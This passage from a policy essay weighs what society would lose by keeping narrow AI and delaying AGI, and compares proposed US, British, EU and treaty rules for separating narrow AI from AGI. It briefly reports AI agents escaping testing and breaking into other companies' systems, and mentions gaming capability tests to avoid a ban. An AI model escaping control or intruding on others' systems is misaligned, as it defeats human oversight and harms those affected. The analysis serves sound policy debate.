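Narrow systems may not bring all the benefits that AGI would, or may bring them years later. The fourth premise of the separation argument is that the safety gained is worth whatever people give up. Judging this premise requires estimating how much AGI would add to the benefits of the AI that society kept, and how much delaying AGI would reduce the danger.

### What tools could deliver

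In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre predicts that people "may lose surprisingly little" without AGI, which he defines by its combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks most fields need better tools more than artificial experts. The world already has nuclear physicists, and powerful software could help biologists and chemists speed up medicine. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought that models the size of GPT-4 could support 20 or 30 years of strong growth even if nobody trained a larger one.

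Besides narrow AI, Aguirre would keep general models that answer questions without acting, and general models that are no better than people. A society that kept only narrow systems would lose today's chatbots and coding assistants, so it would give up much more than Aguirre proposes. He has continued to argue for purpose-built tools under human control, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*. The Foresight Institute has published a detailed scenario of such a future, which helps people imagine it but is not evidence that it would work.

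Aguirre admits that cures for disease would take longer without AGI and calls this a real loss, but he argues that new treatments would be of little use if AI led to war or the collapse of society. He also points out that society can still build AGI later if it waits, but may never get another chance if it loses control of AGI. This is a good argument for waiting, but it doesn't account for the people who would die in the meantime.

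Some effects of AGI would also be unwelcome. Aguirre cites research by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators in which wages rise as AI takes over parts of people's jobs, then collapse once it takes over too much, even though productivity keeps rising. If this is right, most workers could be better off with partial automation than with AGI, unless governments shared out the gains.

### What developers expect from AGI

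In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give Google DeepMind's reasons for building AGI. They accept that not building AGI would prevent any harm from it, but say it would also mean giving up massive benefits. They expect AGI to raise living standards, speed up science and give more people access to expert help.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has estimated what it would be worth if AGI gave everyone in the world a standard of living considered comfortable in a rich country. This would require a tenfold increase in world income, worth about $13,500 trillion today if future income is discounted at 5% a year. At that rate, delaying the whole gain by ten years would reduce its present value by nearly 40%. The estimate describes what AGI might make possible, but doesn't show that it would happen or how long it would take.

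Many of the examples that Shah and colleagues give do not involve AGI.

| Expected benefit | Example | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|
| Better teaching | People who practised with GPT-4 did better at SAT mathematics | General-purpose, but not AGI |
| Diagnosis of genetic disease | Predictions about small changes to proteins help researchers find harmful genes | Narrow |
| New materials | A neural network found 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them stable | Narrow |
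| Better forecasts | People forecast more accurately with help from a language model | General-purpose, but not AGI |
| Research worthy of a Nobel Prize | An autonomous AI scientist, which was still a goal in 2025 | AGI, or close to it |

These examples are better evidence for AI in general than for AGI. The case for AGI depends on the further claim that developers could run many copies of a system as capable as a leading researcher and have them work on different problems at once.

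Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known version of this case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. He thought this could bring treatments for nearly all infectious diseases, prevent or cure most cancers and perhaps double the human lifespan. He also expected slow experiments, scarce data and human institutions to limit the pace.

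Amodei's forecast implies that research would go about ten times as fast. Ten years with AGI would then bring 100 years of progress, 90 more than usual. If narrow tools doubled the normal pace, they would bring 10 extra years of progress in the same decade, about a ninth of what AGI would add. To add half as much as AGI, they would have to make research five and a half times as fast. Someone who accepts Amodei's forecast should therefore doubt that people would lose surprisingly little without AGI.

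### Breast screening, driverless cars and mathematics

Medicine already has good evidence for narrow AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists who used AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, without raising more false alarms. Interim results showed that AI also cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. The trial has not yet shown that AI-supported screening reduces deaths.

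Driverless cars may prevent even more harm. Waymo's own analysis found that its cars had far fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. The company has an interest in that result, and its cars have mostly driven in cities it chose.

Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. If driverless cars everywhere reduced those deaths by 80%, they would save nearly a million lives a year. That would be a huge safety improvement, but it would prevent only about 1.5% of all deaths. Most people die of illnesses such as heart disease and cancer, so how much of AGI's benefit narrow AI can provide depends mainly on what narrow AI can do for medicine.

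The strongest recent evidence for general systems comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI posted a large set of manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on open problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months.

Specialised systems had done nothing comparable. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, which worked only on mathematics, reached silver-medal standard on problems for school pupils. A program can check a formal proof, which gives mathematics a clear test of success, so a specialised system might eventually have solved famous problems too. But general models did so first, which should lower estimates of how much of AGI's scientific benefit narrow AI could supply.

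Here too, what would be lost by stopping depends on which systems society keeps. Mathematicians could go on using the systems that produced these results if a rule banned only more powerful models, but they would lose them if it allowed only narrow AI.

### Why cures may be slow with or without AGI

Unlike a proof, which is finished once somebody has checked it, a new drug has to go through years of trials. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculated that trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier to progress.

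Biological research also requires data that only living things can provide. To learn how several organs work together, researchers have to observe them in animals, according to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*. Moderna's cancer vaccine, which some technology enthusiasts have presented as a discovery by AI, was developed using a modest kind of machine learning common in biomedical research, according to the article. The first trials began in September 2022, before ChatGPT appeared.

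Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, argues in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer* that the promise of such a cure does not withstand scrutiny. In her essay *AI vs Cancer*, she accepts that AI speeds up parts of cancer research and calls for changes in how researchers, funders and policymakers work. Her employer campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so she has a reason to understate its benefits, just as Amodei has a reason to overstate them.

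Both sides may be partly right, because intelligence could increase the number of successful drugs without making each one arrive much sooner. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better drug design raised the success rate from one in ten to five in ten, the same number of trials would yield five times as many successful drugs. AGI might be much better than narrow tools at choosing what to test, but each drug would still need several years of testing in patients.

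### A break-even sum

A simple sum shows how these estimates fit together. Waiting is worthwhile when:

Δ*p* × *L* > *B* × (1 − *s*) × *T*

Here Δ*p* is how much waiting reduces the probability of catastrophe, and *L* is what a catastrophe would destroy. *B* is the yearly benefit of AGI, *s* is the share of it that narrow AI can supply, and *T* is the number of years waited.

If AGI's yearly benefit is 2% of the value a catastrophe would destroy, and narrow AI supplies none of that benefit, waiting ten years for AGI gives up 20% of that value. The wait is then worthwhile only if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than 20 percentage points. This threshold falls to 10 points if narrow AI supplies half the benefit, and to 2 points if it supplies nine tenths.

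| Share that narrow AI supplies | Required fall, 5-year wait | Required fall, 10-year wait | Required fall, 20-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 20 points | 40 points |
| Half | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| Nine tenths | 1 point | 2 points | 4 points |

Every advance in narrow AI therefore reduces the benefit lost by waiting for AGI. People who agree about narrow AI may still disagree about AGI because they estimate the chance of catastrophe differently. For someone who puts that chance at 20%, a ten-year wait is justified only if it halves the chance when narrow AI supplies half the benefit, or cuts it by a tenth when narrow AI supplies nine tenths. Someone who puts the chance at 0.2% can't justify any of the waits in the table, since even removing the danger would lower the chance by only 0.2 percentage points.

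### Bostrom on the cost of delay

Nick Bostrom has reached very different conclusions about delay depending on whose interests he counts. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003) he counted everyone who might ever live. A spacefaring civilization could support an immense number of people, so delaying it would be a great loss. But extinction would be a far greater loss, so he calculated that cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. On this view *L* is so large that almost any delay that reduces the risk is worthwhile.

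Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are alive now. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone will die of something if nobody builds it. His first model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence would keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance that it kills everyone is *x*, building it raises average life expectancy when:

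(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. That limit is so high because the lives are assumed to be very long. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

By the same calculation, a technology that was certain to kill 97% of people would be worth having if it gave the other 3% 1,400 years each, since the average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years. Hardly anyone would agree to that. Bostrom's later models partly address this problem by giving less value to very long lives. He also considers people's concern for their children and grandchildren, but thinks it roughly cancels out because people care about their parents and grandparents too. He deliberately leaves out the interests of future generations. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls this kind of argument for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present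 circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

Bostrom then asks how long people should wait if safety research gradually reduces the risk. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists for the simplest version of his model.

| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
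|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

The yearly falls are proportions, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% down to 18%. When safety research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime. When it is very fast, the risk soon becomes small enough to accept. In this version of the model, people should stop waiting when the risk has fallen to:

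(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the rate after it, and *r* measures how fast safety improves. Bostrom's values are *m*₀ = 0.025, *m*₁ = 0.0007 and *r* = 0.105, which means the risk falls 10% a year. With these values, the formula gives about 19%. A world that started with a 20% risk would launch superintelligence after eight months, with nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone.

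The death rate of 2.5% a year is too high for short delays. Bostrom chose it because it gives people an average of 40 more years of life if their risk of death never changes with age. In reality, most of that risk comes in old age. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. With that rate in the formula, people should wait until the risk from AGI falls to about 6%, which would take more than eleven years instead of eight months.

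This correction has less effect if life after AGI would be much better as well as longer. When Bostrom discounts the future by 3% a year and assumes that life after AGI would be twice as good, the best choice at a starting risk of 20% is to launch at once. With the lower death rate, the best choice is to wait a little over two years, so Bostrom's tables still overstate the case against a short delay.

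Narrow AI could further lengthen the best delay before launching AGI. Bostrom says that a medical breakthrough, possibly from specialised AI, would let more people survive until AGI was safe. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch AGI. This gives supporters of separation a good reason to fund narrow medical AI. But Bostrom thinks such a breakthrough is more likely if AGI is still decades away, and he warns that specialised systems could also raise death rates by helping people make biological weapons.

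He advises developing AGI quickly and then pausing before releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, and in his more detailed models the best pause at that point usually lasts between a few months and a few years. If he is right, waiting a year before AGI exists improves safety less than waiting a year afterwards, which is a serious objection to the strong conclusion. But during a late pause, the finished AGI could escape from testing, as OpenAI's agents did on a smaller scale in July 2026, and a company that had spent billions of dollars on it would be under great pressure to release it.

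### Other dangers and impatient rivals

The break-even calculation leaves out dangers that AGI might avert, such as pandemics and nuclear war, which add to the harm of waiting. If other causes had a 0.2% chance each year of doing as much damage as an AI catastrophe, and AGI would halve that chance, a ten-year wait would add about 1 percentage point of risk. When narrow AI supplies nine tenths of the benefit, that would raise the fall in AI risk needed to justify the wait from 2 percentage points to 3.

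In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), people should wait to deploy AGI as long as safety research reduces risk faster than other dangers add it. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that it would be rational for selfish actors who wanted to survive to accept even more risk.

Rivals who do not wait are a greater problem for this calculation. Suppose a ten-year wait would reduce the probability of catastrophe by 12 points if every leading developer took part, but would achieve nothing if one of them carried on. If there is a one in four chance that they all take part, the expected reduction is only 3 points. That is enough to justify waiting if narrow AI supplies nine tenths of AGI's benefits, but not if it supplies half. Waiting could even increase the probability of catastrophe if careful developers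 stopped and a reckless one built AGI first.

For this reason, many supporters of delay want governments to agree on it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an essay from July that calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, with companies in several countries developing AI slowly and in the open. Bostrom warns that even with an agreed pause, countries might cheat, military programmes might continue in secret, or the pause might become permanent.

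Waiting would also benefit some people and harm others. A healthy 20-year-old could wait 20 years for AGI and still expect to benefit from it, while a 75-year-old with heart disease probably could not. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. However, they would gain only if the treatments reached them, and many poor people still lack medicines that have existed for decades.

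### If adoption sets the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the benefits of AI will come slowly even if the technology improves quickly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people to use the products. Each stage can only go so fast, so they expect the major economic and social effects to take decades. In the classic example, factories began to install electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but productivity rose little until the 1920s because owners first had to redesign their buildings and ways of working.

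Slow adoption seems to reduce the loss from delay, since AGI would bring few benefits in its early years. If its yearly benefit rose steadily over 40 years to 2% of what a catastrophe would destroy, it would reach only 0.5% after ten years. The first decade's benefits would add up to 2.5%, rather than the 20% in the break-even sum. If narrow AI supplied half of that 2.5%, a ten-year wait would need to reduce the risk by only 1.25 percentage points to break even.

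But this holds only if society can catch up after the wait. If adoption takes 40 years no matter when AGI arrives, every later stage also comes ten years late. The total loss is then 20% again, spread over half a century. What people do during the wait therefore matters a lot. Hospitals could improve their records, regulators could make trials faster, and companies could learn to use the AI they already have. AGI would then spread more quickly when it came, and people would get some of the benefits even without it.

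Narayanan and Kapoor believe that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies, and they do not conclude that governments should hold back AGI. They believe that policies designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Their view lowers both sides of the break-even calculation, because waiting would give up fewer benefits but also prevent less danger. Supporters of separation who cite their point about slow adoption still need a separate argument that the danger is large.

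If adoption does limit how soon people benefit, the losses from delay would vary a great deal between fields. Mathematicians can use a proof as soon as a computer has checked it, so they would lose something with every year of delay. Patients might lose much less in the first few years, because regulators and hospitals would need that long to approve and adopt new treatments.

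## How laws and treaties try to tell narrow AI from dangerous AI

The fifth premise of the separation argument is that governments can draw and enforce a legal line between narrow AI and AGI. Campaigners and officials have written several versions. A US bill bases the line mainly on breadth of ability, and a British bill on dangerous skills. European guidelines use a model's type of output and its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A draft treaty limits training compute for everyone, with exceptions.

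Five products show how these rules would work: Google's route planner, a render denoiser, a video generator such as Veo 3, the protein model AlphaFold, and Ask Maps, the Gemini-based assistant in Google Maps. Supporters of separation would want any rule to leave at least the route planner, the denoiser and AlphaFold unrestricted.

### Breadth of ability: the US bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 23 September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published three weeks earlier, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

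The word "match" matters because it would extend a ban on superintelligence to AGI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the introduced bill as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. That is a higher threshold, and a company could stay below it with a system that matched people at every task but beat them at very few.

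The phrase about easy modification prevents a company from avoiding the definition by selling a general model that only answers questions and leaving its customers to turn it into an agent. It does not bring most narrow systems under the definition, because nobody can easily modify a route planner, a denoiser or AlphaFold to do most of what people do. A video generator can attempt many visual tasks but falls far short of people overall. Gemini is the only one of the five that might meet the definition.

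Whether the proposed Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act covers a system would depend on how officials measured the system's abilities. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, calls the proposal naive about this problem (Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Suppose officials use 100 tests and ban any system that beats people on more than half of them. A developer whose model beats people on 52 could make it do worse on two of those and avoid the ban. The result also depends on which people officials choose for comparison, since the same model might beat average adults on 90 tests and experts on only 30.

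Marcus wants an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years. He opposes a permanent ban by one country because he thinks it would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He prefers wording from Anthony Aguirre that would let developers continue with "narrowly-scoped AI tools" and with systems well below the frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. Anyone who wanted to build a more dangerous combination of abilities would first have to convince an independent authority that they could control it. That rule would give companies a standard to meet instead of a permanent prohibition, though somebody would still have to decide which tools are narrowly scoped.

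The bill also has a list of "precursor" traits, which covers much more than its definition of superintelligence. Del Schlangen explains in the libertarian magazine Reason that the bill lists six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also mentions a system's ability to deceive people, modify its own functions and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

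Schlangen points out that the bill's sponsors say today's models can automate research and hack into computers. If they are right, the bill would outlaw models that the leading companies already have. Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

The sponsors might accept the first point, because they think companies are already losing control of their AI. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped control and broken into other companies' systems. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its breach. All three had earlier promised to stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards, but the sponsors complain that none has taken meaningful steps to back up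 that promise. Casar told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk.

These are good reasons for a law, but they concern general-purpose agents, and the list of traits could also cover narrow tools. The drug-discovery software that proposed nerve agents did only one job, yet it gave the kind of help with weapons that the list forbids. AlphaFold is a less clear case, because it predicts the shape of a protein already specified, but a weapon designer could use it to check a design. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. If a court read the weapons trait broadly, the bill could ban some of the tools he hopes for.

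According to Stan, the bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. This part of the bill is much less likely to restrict narrow AI than the list of traits is, because few specialised systems come near 10²⁵ operations.

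The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Casar has said that a "skinny bill" against AI that designs better AI would be a priority in the next Congress. Schlangen notes that the existing bill mentions "recursive self-improvement", the usual term for this, only once and never defines it. A narrower bill would have to define the term, and would then resemble the British approach of regulating particular abilities.

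### Dangerous skills: the British bill

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* has no test for how broad an AI system's abilities are. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on superintelligence, wrote the text with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Lawmakers introduced a version in Parliament on 8 September 2026. The government has refused to back it, and British bills rarely pass without government support.

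Under ControlAI's draft, a system counts as a superintelligence if it can seriously damage British security because of its ability to neutralize, get around or displace the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. A narrow system could therefore qualify, such as a program that can only hack but does so well enough to pose this threat.

Since nobody wants to wait for such a system to appear, the draft also restricts four "precursor skills":

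- Cyberattack means breaking into computer systems without permission.
- Manipulation means persuading or deceiving people into doing things that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm.
- Acquiring money means gaining or controlling enough money, credit or income to pay for infrastructure, staff or other resources.
- Developing high-risk technology means designing, making, altering or buying things such as chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or dangerous vehicles and robots.

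A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently", without meaningful human direction. A person who only supplies resources or carries out the system's instructions does not count as directing it. This sensibly addresses Yudkowsky's worry about tools, because a program that plans an attack for an obedient human to carry out would still have the skill.

The draft separately bans AI that does AI research with substantial autonomy. This ban and the limits on hacking and manipulation cover the specialties that the defensible version of the second premise excludes. A rule based on breadth would not cover an AI that is superhuman at hacking but has no other abilities.

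Anyone who deliberately or recklessly helps to develop superintelligence could go to prison for life, and a company could face a penalty of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Work designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill counts as helping. Developers cannot defend themselves by showing that they intended to produce benefits, followed a voluntary safety code or made the improvement as part of research for another purpose.

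This could cause trouble for useful narrow systems. Suppose a security company builds a program that breaks into hospital networks, with the hospitals' permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. The same program could break into a network without permission, so making it much better at its job might be a crime, and its benefit to hospitals would be no defence. Improving an automated trading program's profits could raise the same problem, because the program controls money without human direction. Under the draft, a precursor skill must indicate that superintelligence is close, and the program's developer might argue that better trading does not. But few investors would want to test that argument in court, because the maximum sentence is life in prison.

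The draft also covers skills that are harmless in themselves but transfer to dangerous ones. A model that becomes better at programming usually becomes better at hacking, because both require understanding how software works and fails. The government would have to issue rules on identifying and managing such abilities, filtering training data, and preventing training from rewarding dangerous behaviour. These rules would affect almost every general-purpose model, since nearly all write code.

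The draft's rules should have little effect on a denoiser. The draft defines AI as any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify, which includes nearly every neural network, but it also requires the burden on each developer to be proportionate to the risk of improving a precursor skill. Training a network to remove grain from a picture or predict the traffic on a bridge does not teach it to hack. The minister would also have to publish the reasoning behind the rules and review it at least every six months, which would give developers a chance to challenge rules that reached too far.

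AlphaFold would probably be permitted as well, because scientists choose the protein and decide what to do with the result. The drug-discovery software might also be permitted, since chemists gave it the aim of finding toxic molecules and would have had to make any weapon themselves. The requirement of independence thus protects ordinary scientific tools, but it also permits one that could help a skilled murderer. A video generator does not act independently either, but if it learned which faces and voices people find most convincing, regulators might treat that as a skill that transfers to manipulation.

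Inspectors could enter business premises and test AI systems, and large suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it and, as far as they know, for what. But the law would apply only if a substantial part of the work took place in the United Kingdom, or if someone there directed it. It would cover Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but not a superintelligence that a company built entirely in California or Beijing. The draft would therefore require the government to seek an international ban.

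### Type of output and compute: the European guidelines

Unlike the American and British bills, the European Union's AI Act is already law. It regulates general-purpose models instead of banning them, and defines them as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because that definition is open to dispute, the European Commission published guidelines with a simpler test in July 2025. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate either language or images or video from text.

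For a language model, training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. A fairly small model with 1 billion parameters therefore reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²³

A text-to-video generator above this level counts as general-purpose. The Commission accepts that such models usually have narrower abilities than language models, but reasons that people can use them for many tasks because they can make so many kinds of picture. Two months later, Wiedemer and colleagues found that Veo 3 had abilities it had not been trained for, which is a better reason for the classification.

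The Commission also gives examples of models that do not count even if their training took 10²⁴ operations, such as those that only transcribe speech, play chess or video games, forecast the weather or increase the resolution of images. Denoisers are similar to models that increase image resolution, so the rule should not affect film studios that use them. The numerical test is only a guide. A model that meets it is exempt if it has no real generality, and a model that does not meet it can still count if it is unusually general.

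The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Google does not publish Gemini's training compute, but the leading Gemini models are almost certainly above this level. As the model's provider, Google has these duties whether people use Gemini in a chatbot or to find a café.

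This is the clearest of the four rules about which systems are narrow, partly because a company on the wrong side of the line has to do more paperwork but does not have to shut down. Its weakness is that the type of output is a poor guide to danger. A model that designs viral genomes produces neither language nor pictures, so the test does not normally cover it, however many operations its training took. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI took more account of this danger. It required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

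### Compute limits with exceptions: the draft treaty

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Karnofsky criticized in 2012 when it was called the Singularity Institute, published a draft treaty. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it could be built safely. People would keep access to current AI applications that are safe.

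The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ could go ahead under monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Developers could use no more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. The table compares these thresholds with the European and American ones. The table's times assume 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second.

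| Training compute | Time on 1,000 chips | What happens above this level |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 7 hours | Draft treaty: monitoring |
| 10²³ | 3 days | EU: models that generate language, images or video normally count as general-purpose. Draft treaty: no further training of existing models |
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | Draft treaty: ban on training |
| 10²⁵ | 9.5 months | EU: presumption of systemic risk. US bill: pause |

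The main advantage of regulating compute is that inspectors can count chips before anyone knows what a model will be able to do. To allow this, the draft would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed in the table, a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest the rule exempts, would take 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. A secret cluster small enough to be exempt would therefore not be much use for building AGI.

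Most narrow systems are far below the limits. The denoiser trained on *Finding Dory* took about two days to train. Even on an H100 running at full speed, about 10¹⁵ operations a second, that would total 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a sixtieth of the level at which monitoring begins. Google's travel-time networks are probably small too. But a studio that renders its films on a large cluster of graphics processors might have to move them to a monitored site, even though the films themselves raise no concern.

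Biology models are harder to separate from dangerous AI by the amount of computation used to train them. Outside estimates put the training of AlphaFold 2 at a few times 10²¹ operations, which the draft treaty would not restrict. ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, used slightly more than 10²⁴ and would have been illegal under the treaty without special permission. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for safety tests, driverless cars, medical technology and other fields that its director judged safe, and could let developers in those fields exceed 10²⁴ operations under supervision.

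These exceptions closely follow the separation argument by letting useful specialised systems grow while general ones stop. But officials would again have to decide which systems are really specialised, a problem that compute limits were supposed to avoid. A company could describe a general model trained on medical journals as medical technology. Film is not among the named exceptions, so a new video generator above the limit would need the director's approval. The director might reasonably refuse, because improving video generators also seems to make them more general.

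Compute limits also become weaker over time. If engineers halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, work that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take 10²⁴ in a little over three years. The draft would therefore also restrict some research into better training methods, though such research would be much harder to police than a large data center. These restrictions would slow narrow AI too, because a more efficient way to train a language model may work just as well for a weather model.

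Any such treaty would need the United States to join, and the prospects in September 2026 were poor. Roll Call reported that President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". Sanders urged him to work with China's president, Xi Jinping, on limits that would include a ban on superintelligence.

### Where the rules disagree

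Some entries below depend on how courts or regulators would interpret unclear wording, and the US and British entries cover proposals rather than laws.

| System | US bill | British draft | EU guidelines | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Allowed | Allowed | Not general-purpose | Allowed |
| Render denoiser | Allowed | Allowed | Not general-purpose | Allowed, but large render farms may need monitoring |
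| Video generator | Allowed, unless it reaches the 10²⁵ threshold for the pause | Allowed, with possible checks on manipulation | General-purpose above 10²³ | New training above 10²⁴ needs an exception |
| Protein model | Banned if it helps to design weapons | Allowed while scientists direct it | Not general-purpose | AlphaFold 2 allowed, the largest models need an exception |
| Maps assistant | Gemini paused, and perhaps banned for its traits | Gemini's developers must avoid improving dangerous skills | General-purpose, almost certainly with systemic risk | Existing model can probably stay, a much larger successor could not |

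All of the rules cover the model behind Ask Maps but not the route planner or the denoiser. A government could therefore use any of them to stop the next Gemini while keeping traffic forecasts and film denoising. This refutes the claim that nobody can write a workable definition of narrow AI.

The rules differ on how to treat the video generator and the protein model because each rule was written with a different danger in mind. The European guidelines and the treaty use training compute and range of uses as warning signs of AGI, so they are stricter with video generators than with AlphaFold. The US bill's weapons trait concerns misuse, so it is stricter with biology. The British draft is aimed at systems that can do harm without human direction, which neither product can do.

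A single definition is therefore unlikely to handle both loss of control and misuse well. Lawmakers could use compute to decide which developers must submit to inspection, and test for independent hacking, persuasion and AI research to decide which models may proceed. They could regulate biological tools separately, for instance by restricting who can use the most capable ones, rather than banning chemistry software as a step towards superintelligence. This would be more complicated than banning everything above a certain level of ability, but much less likely to sacrifice the benefits that separating narrow AI from AGI is meant to preserve.

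Enforcement remains a problem. The European rules work because companies want to sell in Europe and can afford to comply. A ban would require the same companies to give up what they regard as their most valuable product, and every country able to build that product would have to enforce the ban.

### Preferring narrow tools without a ban

Public agencies could favour narrow AI without waiting for any of these laws. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) proposes that an agency choose a narrow tool whenever one can solve the problem and the data, methods and expertise to build it are available. If no narrow tool is viable, the agency can consider a general-purpose model but should record why it needs one.

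Relins and Birks, policing researchers at the University of Leeds, distinguish narrow systems from general-purpose models for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. To build a face-matching system, developers have to define a correct match, collect labelled examples and count the errors. They can then compare error rates across ethnic groups, and the results help the next police force that buys a similar system. A force can prompt a general-purpose model and get summaries of witness statements within minutes, without anyone having decided what a good summary is.

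Human checking does not easily solve this. An officer can weigh a face match against other evidence, such as whether the suspect was in the city that day. But to tell whether a summary left out a crucial sentence, the officer has to read the whole statement, which takes up most of the time the summary saved.

A police force could measure the accuracy of such output, although Relins and Birks conclude that nobody can. It could compare 1,000 summaries with the original statements. If 40 had serious omissions, the error rate would be 4%, give or take a little over one percentage point. The force would have to agree on what counts as serious and repeat the work when the supplier changed the model, which would be expensive but possible. As Relins and Birks acknowledge, narrow systems have their own poor record in criminal justice, including biased face recognition and unreliable predictions of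 who will reoffend.

Their most useful suggestion for separation is to classify a product by "the model, not the wrapper", so that the whole product counts as general-purpose if any step in it uses a general-purpose model. An ambulance service that chose Ask Maps to direct its drivers would have to explain why an ordinary route planner was not enough, and it would probably struggle. It would have a better case for using a general-purpose model to summarize emergency calls in dozens of languages.

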